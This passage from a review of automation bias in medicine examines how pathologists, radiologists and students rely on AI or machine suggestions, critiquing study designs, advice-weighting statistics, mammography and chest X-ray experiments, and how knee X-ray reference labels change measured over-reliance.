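There were 19 overturned answers with the countdown and 19 without it. Their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points against 19.4. However, Rosbach and colleagues ran no significance test on these small groups, and the errors within each group varied so much that chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Their evidence that people rely more on the machine under time pressure is firmer. Across all the answers, the average score on the measure that stays between 0 and 1 rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a statistically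 significant difference.

More experienced participants relied less on the machine. The score fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15), so the most experienced group scored about 0.18 below the least experienced. Only two participants had under 5 years of experience and three had 10–15, so the trend rests mostly on comparing the 5–10 and over-15 groups. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied a little less on the machine, though this effect was borderline significant.

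Greater confidence in the assisted answers was associated with more reliance on the machine. The researchers suggest that people who feel reassured by the machine may follow it more readily. It is just as plausible that people feel more confident because their answers are close to the machine's number.

A smaller French study supports the finding on experience. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies from the larynx with and without software. The software raised their accuracy for invasive cancer from 90.2% to 92.7%. But on four slides, pathologists who had recognised a cancer without the software missed it when shown the software's wrong answer. Less experienced pathologists accepted answers that were far too mild, while the specialists' mistakes were less serious.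 The software had marked all of these wrong answers as uncertain.

### How much weight would be right

Moving towards advice is often sensible. Suppose that a pathologist and a machine are equally accurate, each with a typical error of 15 points, and that their errors are independent. The average of their two answers has a typical error of only 10.6 points, because some of their errors cancel out. A weight of 0.5 is then the best possible choice. If one is more accurate than the other, the best weight for the machine is:

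w = (person's error)² / ((person's error)² + (machine's error)²)

If a pathologist's estimate is typically off by 15 percentage points, the machine's estimate should get a weight of 0.2 when its own typical error is 30 points, and 0.69 when it is 10.

In the experiment, the machine's number was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. The two were therefore about equally good, and a careful person who knew only this would choose a weight close to 0.44. It is harder to judge whether their errors are independent, because both estimates are based on the same image and the same cells may cause errors in both. *Evaluating Cellularity Estimation Methods* reports only a small correlation between another program's errors and those of pathologists.

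People usually give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32 for advisers who seemed poor, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.48 for those who seemed good. Clinicians appear more willing to follow algorithms. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) found that family doctors gave a cancer risk calculator about as much weight as their own judgement. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm a weight of 0.44 and another clinician 0.31.

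A weight of 0.44 therefore doesn't show bias by itself, but applying it to every image can still be a bad policy. Rosbach's machine was very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many others. The ideal pathologist would follow it closely when it was accurate and ignore it when it was far off, rather than always moving about halfway.

An average can also hide how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and copies it the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In their own task, judging the mix of two colours, most people did compromise. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated the best possible use of advice for each answer. Their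 participants gave better advisers more weight but still favoured their own judgement too much, even when the researchers told them how accurate they and their advisers were.

### What two sessions cannot separate

In most advice experiments, participants give an estimate, see the advice and are immediately asked to revise their answer. In Rosbach and colleagues' design, pathologists saw the machine's number from the start of a second session, two weeks after the first. This is closer to how a clinic would use the software, and the first session gives each pathologist's unaided answer, which the Essen experiment lacked. But a pathologist may give a different answer to the same image after two weeks even without a machine, and the design can't separate that variation from the machine's influence.

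This problem is easy to underestimate. Even imaginary pathologists who never looked at the machine's number would tend to give a second answer on the machine's side of their first, because the machine's number and the second answer both depend on the true percentage. The table compares regression weights for these imaginary pathologists with those for the real ones. It assumes that the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that pathologist and machine make independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, with the pathologist making a fresh error each time.

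| Answers included | Reported weights (own, machine) | Weights if nobody looked at the machine (own, machine) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.42 |
| Machine closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.16, 0.74 |
| First estimate closer to the truth than the machine | 0.64, 0.30 | 0.74, 0.16 |

In the second row, the imaginary pathologists' first estimate was often far off by chance, so a second look brings them closer to both the true percentage and the machine's number. This even makes them seem to recognise good advice.

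This is the extreme case, because real pathologists probably misjudge the same image in much the same way each time. If half the variance in their errors repeats, the machine's weight for all answers drops from 0.42 to 0.21, well below the reported 0.44. The weight of 0.30 for poor advice is also about twice what the extreme case produces. Some of the pull is therefore probably real, but the regression can't show how much.

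The same doubt applies to time pressure. The countdown made unaided estimates less accurate, and raising the imaginary pathologists' error from 15 to 17 points lifts the machine's weight from 0.42 to 0.47 even though they rely on it no more than before. Less experienced people may likewise score higher for reliance because their answers vary more. Some of the 38 overturned answers could also be due to chance, where someone's first estimate was close to the 25% threshold and the second happened to fall on the other side. The researchers published the participants' answers, so anyone could roughly estimate how many were due to chance by counting how often people crossed the threshold away from the machine's answer.

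Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from practice, because every pathologist worked alone first. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues dealt with this by randomising the order of the sessions for each pathologist, although that doesn't remove the variation between one reading and the next.

A third session without the machine would measure that variation directly. The BraTS metastasis challenge has such data, because its neuroradiologists outlined each tumour twice by hand before correcting a draft. Researchers could also show different numbers to different pathologists. If half of them see 15% for an image and the other half see 35%, the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the 20-point gap between the numbers shown, is the weight they give the machine's number, and variation between readings largely averages out. But researchers would have to invent some of the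 advice, which Rosbach and colleagues had chosen not to do.

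## Mammograms and chest X-rays: when and how the machine's mark is shown

Unlike Rosbach and colleagues, researchers in two experiments published in 2023 made up the machine's answers. They told radiologists that the answers came from an AI program and made some of them wrong on purpose.

In one of these experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a grade suggested by a program. The radiologists used BI-RADS categories, a standard scale from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (probably cancer) that guides what happens next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the program. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

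| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists graded mammograms about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced group graded fewer than half correctly. The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

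Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have graded those 12 without one. If the images were unusually hard, that would explain part of the drop from 80% to 20%, but probably not all of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the program was simulated and wrong in 30% of the later cases. A better program would mislead radiologists less often, but they might also trust it more, so that each remaining error did more harm.

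### Later experiments with real programs and with residents

The closest follow-up is *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, based in Nottingham, recruited ten readers from the English breast screening service with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial program that scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and outlined those scoring 10 or more. The researchers had picked the cases so that the program missed a cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

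For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

False marks did not cause similar harm. On the 14 normal mammograms with a false mark, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with the marks. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

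The study is limited by its small size, its use of a single program, and its readers, who had little experience of working with AI and always read unaided first. In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns that radiologists who are used to a good program may not notice when an update makes it worse. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on its own patients (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

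False marks mislead inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms on scans of the brain's arteries. The inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without software, but only 7 when the software wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones.

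Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents. The residents read invented reports of breast images, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, and chose the next step for the patient. Early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Because the residents worked from written reports, the study did not test how they read images.

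Experience therefore seems to protect readers from false marks. The Nottingham readers had plenty of experience and still missed cancers that the machine had not marked, perhaps because a reader can examine a false mark and reject it but has no reason to look again when a mark is missing.

### The same wrong results, with and without a box

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested that software could show the probability of each output, that hospitals could teach radiologists how the system reaches its results, and that radiologists should feel accountable for their own decisions. The mammogram experiment did not test these safeguards, but the other 2023 experiment tested how the presentation of a result changes its influence.

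In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

In the first session, the radiologists had no AI result. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared on every X-ray, and the experimenter also read the result aloud. The results were identical in all three sessions and wrong on the same 12 X-rays, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy chests labelled abnormal. Only the circumstances changed:

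- In one session, the experimenter said that the result would stay in the patient's file.
- In another, the experimenter said that it would be deleted.
- In the last, the result would stay in the file, and a box surrounded the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

One radiologist suspected that the experiment was about the readers' own behaviour, so the researchers analysed only the other five.

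| Session | Cancers missed, when the result wrongly said "Normal" | Unnecessary follow-up, when the result wrongly said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results raised both kinds of error in every session, although the rise in unnecessary follow-up with the box narrowly missed statistical significance. In an older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, 21% of readers who used the software reported a cancer it had failed to mark, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

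The differences between the three AI sessions are much less certain. With five readers and four cancers, each session had only 20 answers, so the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three answers. The gap between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two answers out of 40.

The apparent benefit of the box is also puzzling, because boxes appeared only on X-rays labelled abnormal and so never on the four cancers labelled normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on other X-rays and left them more attention for these four. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen each X-ray three times, so practice could explain the improvement just as well.

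### Keeping a record of the machine's answer

The order of the "kept" and "deleted" sessions varied between radiologists, so practice is less likely to explain the difference between the sessions. Radiologists followed a false "Abnormal" significantly more often when they believed the result would stay in the file. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with a recorded result seems legally safer. The radiologists were less likely to miss cancers when the result would be deleted, but this difference wasn't significant. No patient or court would see these files, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect is in a clinic.

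This complicates Dratsch's suggestion about accountability. Radiologists may look harder if they expect to answer for a missed cancer, but they may simply agree with the software if they expect to have to explain why they contradicted it.

Deleting the results would also cause a problem, because a hospital without records can't find out where its software fails. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to write one line each time they overrule the software or it overrules them. If a department kept this log for quality control, apart from the patients' files, that might remove some of the pressure to agree with the software, but Bernstein and colleagues tested only keeping and deleting the results.

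### What readers do with a box

Breast screening programmes in many countries have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used this arrangement to study how people treat boxes drawn by another reader. Four radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers for 220 women. On each mammogram they saw the boxes of a first reader, either one of five other radiologists or a commercial program. All the boxes looked the same, and the second readers could keep them, dismiss them or add new ones. The table combines both kinds of first reader and counts each breast once for each second reader.

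| First reader's result | Readings | What the second reader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 (4%) |
| Missed the cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Cleared it in 193 (49%) |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | Raised a false alarm in 55 (6%) |

The second readers rarely dismissed a correct box, and they cleared about half of the false alarms. They found fewer than four in ten of the missed cancers, some of which were probably hard to see. They were best at clearing false alarms that looked harmless, removing 63% of the program's false boxes around large benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those around benign masses.

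Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when the researchers told them whether the first reader was a person or the program, compared with 13.6% when the researchers hid this. They were about twice as likely to correct an error made by the program as one made by a colleague, mainly by dismissing the program's false alarms. The program raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was still lower when it read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

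This need not contradict the case for blinding in MIDOG, because the pathologists there saw no earlier label and so had no opinion to defer to. The Strasbourg readers saw an opinion either way, and knowing its source apparently helped them judge it. If a project has to show a machine's label, it is probably better to say that the label came from a machine than to leave people to guess.

Boxes also change where radiologists look. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot study with chest X-rays, readers shown boxes found the lesion sooner, looked at it longer and took longer overall. Jessie Gommers and colleagues in Nijmegen tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With the software, the radiologists looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast. RSNA reports that their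 overall accuracy rose, while sensitivity, specificity and reading time showed no clear change. Covering less of the breast saves effort when the software has marked every cancer, but a cancer it missed may lie in the part the radiologist didn't look at.

### PRAIM: an alert only after the radiologist's own reading

One way to avoid this problem is to show nothing until the radiologist has finished. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this in Germany's screening service. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

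Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The study's software, Vara, adds what its makers call a safety net. If a radiologist records a mammogram as normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she either changes her assessment or rejects the alert. No alert appears if she has already flagged the mammogram as suspicious.

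At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women. The table follows what happened to the alerts.

| Step | Women | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The software rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| The radiologist had judged it normal, so an alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| The conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
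| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to the software, and about half of the alerts they accepted did not lead to a recall. At publication, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had marked real cancers, because finding out takes two to three years of follow-up.

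Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim is probably too strong, because another radiologist read every mammogram and might have flagged some of the cancers.

The same program also tags the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's list before anyone opens them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

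In the group read with the software, the radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000 women. In the comparison group, where both radiologists reported in other software, they found 25 among 107,164 mammograms that the program had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers are too small, and the groups too different, to prove that the tag made radiologists miss cancers, but over-reliance on it would produce this pattern. Any such loss is much smaller than the safety net's contribution of up to 8 cancers per 10,000 women.

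### Radiologists chose when to use the software

In PRAIM, which was not a randomised trial, radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the Vara software, and some let its tags guide the decision. These radiologists used Vara to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Vara lacked some useful functions, such as enlarging all four images at once, and a consensus conference is easier when all readers have marked their findings in the same program.

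As a result, the comparison group contained more of the suspicious mammograms, which made the Vara software look less useful than it was. Before any adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues then weighted the data to balance the two groups by radiologist and by the software's rating. After weighting, the rates were 6.7 with the software and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6%, and the software group had slightly fewer recalls.

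More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the adjustment. A placebo analysis supports the adjustment, since the same method found almost no difference (0.8%) where the software could have had no effect. However, some of the researchers work for Vara, and a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment. Radiologists who distrusted the alerts could also avoid them, so the 48% acceptance rate may not apply to those who have to use the software.

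### Does deciding first help?

PRAIM can't show whether an alert after the reading is better than a mark during it, because it had no group that saw the alerts from the start. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) made that comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animals' X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others recorded a provisional decision first. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful.

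Doctors who decide before seeing the program's mark are therefore less influenced by its good advice as well as its bad. In an invented example, a radiologist and a program disagree on 100 findings, and one of them is right each time. The table shows how many findings she gets right if she follows the program at the same rate whether it is right or wrong.

| | Follows the program in 50% of cases | Follows the program in 30% of cases |
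|---|---|---|
| Program right in 30 of the 100 | 50 | 58 |
| Program right in 60 of the 100 | 50 | 46 |

Becoming more independent helps a radiologist only if the program is usually wrong when the two disagree. PRAIM's high threshold for alerts is therefore sensible, because radiologists decide for themselves and the software interrupts them only when the evidence is strong. One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 160 among all screened women.

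Pesapane recommends that all residents read the image before seeing the machine's mark, calling this the easiest protection against anchoring. The advice is reasonable for beginners, whom false marks mislead most, and reading first also leaves a record of the unaided answer. But the evidence on clinicians comes from one small experiment with veterinarians and one large study without a suitable comparison group.

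### Showing how reliable the software is

Dratsch's suggestion to display probabilities depends on people trusting a doubtful result less. The residents in Dusunceli Atman's study saw a percentage with every case, and the beginners still followed the wrong ones. A cancer score shows how suspicious something looks, not how reliable the software is on that image. In the Nottingham study, a cancer that the software missed had no mark, so there was no score to make a reader doubt the result.

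Manisha Bahl and colleagues in Boston tried to fill this gap with a guide to how reliable the software is on each mammogram. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the results they presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. The guide places each case in one of three zones. In one, the radiologist can rely on the software's finding of cancer, and in another, on its finding of no cancer. In the uncertain zone, the guide suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

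| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (sensitivity) | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Cleared women who had no cancer (negative predictive value) | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the sensitivity with the zones as 93% rather than 95%. Either figure would be a large improvement, but there are reasons for caution. A third of the women whom the unaided radiologists cleared had cancer, so cancer must have been far more common in the test set than in screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has it. Specificity and the overall ability to separate cancers from normal cases did not differ significantly between the methods, so some of the gain may have come from radiologists becoming more willing to suspect cancer. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

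The averages also don't show what happened when the software was wrong with high confidence. Labelling a negative result as reliable could make radiologists search even less. Warnings don't always work either, as the French larynx study showed. Hiding results in the uncertain zone might work better than labelling them, because readers would have to rely on their own judgment. Bahl's published results don't test that.

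### The cost of a correction

A radiologist can reject a box with one click, but somebody who disagrees with an outline usually has to redraw it. If disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, people may agree more often. The clearest test comes from outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and inserted errors. Some workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one.

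The workers who had to supply the right figure reported fewer errors and let more wrong figures through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra effort apparently made people more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong.

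Equal accuracy can still leave a medical dataset worse off, because missed errors do more harm than needless corrections. Correcting a good mask mostly wastes time, since the new mask will be about as good as the old one. An error that the reviewer misses becomes training data, like the missing rib ends in TotalSegmentator.

Beck and colleagues also offered some workers a bonus for accuracy, which made no difference. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how workers treated the rest. Dratsch and colleagues had opened with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but every radiologist saw them, so the effect is unknown.

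Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the definition of the emissions to spot. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

None of the workers were clinicians, and checking a number in a table is very different from judging the edge of a tumour. Researchers could run the same test on doctors by asking one group only to flag bad outlines and another to flag and repair them. BraTS already partly separates flagging from repair, because its approvers can return a faulty outline to the volunteer. Tools such as nnInteractive instead make the repair itself quicker.

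Another non-medical study suggests that quick corrections aren't necessarily independent. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five that a program had already divided into labelled segments. The program's draft reduced the average time per video from 190 to 146 seconds.

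The volunteers accepted only 24% of the program's segments unchanged. They moved the start or end of 65%, relabelled 50%, and split or merged 57%, often making several changes to the same segment. By these measures they checked the draft thoroughly, but they deleted no segments and moved the edges by little more than a second on average. They also agreed with each other somewhat more than they did without the draft.

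Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the volunteers did not passively accept the draft but may still have based their adjustments on its structure, much as the Essen physicians stayed close to a faulty contour. To detect this, a medical project would need to log how far its doctors moved each edge and how often they removed a machine's finding or added one it had missed.

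## Knee X-rays: who decides that the machine was wrong

Anyone who counts over-reliance first has to decide when the machine was wrong. A biopsy can determine whether a mammogram showed cancer, but for a worn knee the reference is usually another doctor's opinion of the same X-ray. A 2026 study scored the same people's answers against two such opinions and reached different conclusions about whether the machine had helped them, depending on which one it used.

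### Why grade 1 is uncertain

Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Cartilage doesn't show on an X-ray, so they judge its loss from the width of the gap between the thigh bone and the shin bone. They also look for osteophytes, which are bony spurs at the edge of the joint, and for hardened bone. *Serum biomarkers reflecting progression of knee osteoarthritis* defines the grades as follows:

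| Grade | Spurs | Joint gap | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal | None |
| 1 | Possible | Doubtful narrowing | None |
| 2 | Definite | Possible narrowing | None |
| 3 | Several | Moderate narrowing | Hardened bone |
| 4 | Large | Severe narrowing | Marked hardening, deformed bone |

"Possible" and "doubtful" describe the reader's uncertainty as much as the knee. *ClinNet* (2026) reports that doctors disagree most in early disease, especially around grade 1. Surgeons typically consider replacing a knee from grade 3 (*Knee-xRAI*, 2026), so confusing grades 0, 1 and 2 rarely affects whether a surgeon operates. But it matters a great deal for a dataset in which each knee must be labeled healthy or diseased.

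Researchers disagree on where grade 1 belongs. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Is a Risk Factor for the Development of Dementia* groups grades 0 and 1 as no or minimal disease. *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* groups grades 1 and 2 as mild disease. *Similar 1-year tibial implant migration, but higher continuous migration with cementless fixation*, a study of knee implants, groups grades 1 to 3 as moderate.

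The rule for settling disagreements also affects which knees count as having osteoarthritis. In *Radiographic knee osteoarthritis is associated with higher lumbar spine bone mineral density*, two surgeons graded each knee, and if they were one grade apart, they used the higher grade. So a knee that one surgeon graded 1 and the other graded 2 counted as having osteoarthritis. In *Association between knee osteoarthritis and volumetric bone mineral density*, a third reader settled disagreements, so such a knee could have been classified either way.

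### Fifty X-rays, two sets of correct answers

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to label 50 knee X-rays as showing osteoarthritis or not. Some projects use non-experts with software to save doctors' time. Each student labelled all 50 X-rays twice, once alone and once with a classifier, at least 28 days apart. The order of the two sessions was random.

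The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public collection. By its labels, 25 knees had grade 0 and 25 had grade 2 or higher. The researchers left out grade 1, both here and in the other X-rays from the collection that they had used to train the classifier. They picked the 50 images so that the classifier would be wrong on 15, with eight missed cases and seven false alarms. A nearly perfect classifier would have given the students few chances to over-rely on it.

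In the session with the classifier, a student first ticked the signs she saw, gave her own diagnosis and rated her confidence. She then saw the classifier's answer, with a confidence score and a coloured map of the areas that influenced it, and could keep her diagnosis or change it. The session recorded her unaided answer moments before she saw the classifier's, which avoided the problem of the two-week gap between answers in the tumour cell experiment.

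After a first look at the results, the researchers doubted the public labels and had a panel grade the X-rays again. One radiologist and two residents each graded all 50 on the full scale, plus ten extra images chosen to include more of grade 1. They didn't see the public labels, the classifier's answers, the students' answers or each other's grades. If all three gave a knee grade 0, or all three gave it grade 2 or higher, the panel accepted that result. They discussed the rest.

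| Public label | Panel: grade 0 | Panel: grade 1 | Panel: grade 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Grade 2 or higher (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The panel called 23 of the 50 knees grade 1. These knees have no yes-or-no answer, so the researchers left them out of their main analysis. They then scored the students' answers against both sets of labels.

| Scored against | Images | Correct alone | Correct with the classifier | p-value |
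|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The classifier helped when results were scored against the public labels, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was half as large and not statistically significant when the panel was the reference.

The students' higher scores against the panel are less impressive than they look, because the panel found osteoarthritis in 21 of the 27 remaining knees. Answering "osteoarthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. The students' gain was still significant against the panel in a second test, which compared each student's two scores (p=0.037).

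### The gain came mostly from the uncertain knees

The classifier's answers changed the students' minds in both directions. The table counts these changes against the public labels.

| Images | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 that the panel could place | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| 23 that the panel called grade 1 | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |

Of the net gain of 125 correct answers, 90 were on the 23 knees that the panel of three doctors could not classify as healthy or diseased. Each of these knees still has a public label of healthy or diseased, and the classifier matched that label on 15 of them. Students who followed the classifier on these knees therefore often switched to the public label and scored a point.

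The classifier may have learned the public readers' habits with borderline knees and passed them on to the students, as the Korean radiotherapy network passed on one expert's contouring. Or it may have detected real signs of disease that the public readers also saw and the panel considered too faint. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Baltay and colleagues had expected the classifier to share the public labels' errors, but report that their data don't support this. Of the five knees that the panel moved from grade 0 to grade 2 or higher, the classifier had labeled three as osteoarthritis, disagreeing with the kind of label it was trained on.

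Most of the drop in the classifier's measured benefit came from removing images rather than from better labels. The researchers measured the benefit as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct answer with the classifier divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect. On the same 27 knees, the ratio was 1.14 with the public labels and 1.16 with the panel's, and neither was significant. On the 23 uncertain knees alone, it was 1.37 with the public labels.

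### Two reasons why over-reliance halved

Measured over-reliance, the share of all answers in which a student agreed with the machine when it was wrong, fell from 15.6% with the public labels to 7.8% with the panel's, although the students' behavior was the same. An intermediate step separates the two causes of this drop.

| Images and labels | Images on which the classifier was wrong | Over-reliance, share of all answers | Share of the classifier's errors that students accepted |
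|---|---|---|---|
| All 50, public labels | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| 27, public labels | 7 | 11.4% | 44% |
| 27, panel's labels | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |

Dropping the 23 uncertain knees removed 4.2 points, and relabelling removed the other 3.6. The values in the last column, which adjust for the classifier's lower error rate on the smaller set, also fall.

The part due to relabelling comes from the five X-rays that the panel moved from grade 0 to grade 2 or higher. The classifier had labelled three of them "osteoarthritis", so 101 answers changed from over-reliance to sensible agreement. It had labelled the other two "healthy", so 51 answers changed from sensible agreement to over-reliance. The researchers report a tiny p-value for the net change, but all 152 answers concern the same five knees. If the panel had graded two or three of them differently, the figure would have changed a lot.

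### Counting the uncertain knees three ways

Baltay and colleagues also kept all 50 images and counted grade 1 first as healthy, then as osteoarthritis.

| The 23 uncertain knees | Odds ratio for the classifier's help | Over-reliance, share of all answers | Share of over-reliance that accepted missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.16 | 7.8% | 100% |
| Counted as healthy | 1.02 | 13.9% | 30% |
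| Counted as osteoarthritis | 1.11 | 20.9% | 100% |

None of the three odds ratios is statistically significant, so the doubt about the classifier's benefit doesn't depend on how grade 1 is counted. The over-reliance rate does depend on it, ranging from 8% to 21% of answers. The counting rule also determines whether the students mostly accepted missed disease or mostly accepted false alarms, which anyone designing a warning for them would need to know.

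The 100% in the first row is also less informative than it seems. The classifier was right about all six knees that the panel called healthy, so students had no false alarms to accept.

Laboratory tests that sometimes return an unclear result raise the same problem. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to discard those results. One option it gives is to report performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. It also warns that leaving out patients who are hard to diagnose makes a test look better than it will be in use. In the knee study the uncertainty is in the reference rather than the test, but counting the uncertain cases both ways still works. The second and third rows are therefore more useful than the first.

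The choice of labels also affected the secondary results. The students had filled in a personality questionnaire, and more extraverted students were significantly less accurate when judged against the public labels. When students were judged against the panel, the association reversed and was no longer significant. Baltay and colleagues sensibly draw no conclusion about personality from this, since some unstable associations are likely with 51 students and six traits and abilities to test.

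### Neither set of labels is the truth

The panel's grades are not obviously more reliable than the public dataset's labels. Its three members agreed only slightly before their discussion, with a kappa of 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. The two surgeons in the dementia study reached 0.65. The knee set had many borderline cases, which may explain part of the difference. The panel's members were within one grade of each other 84% of the time, but a one-grade difference can change the yes-or-no answer.

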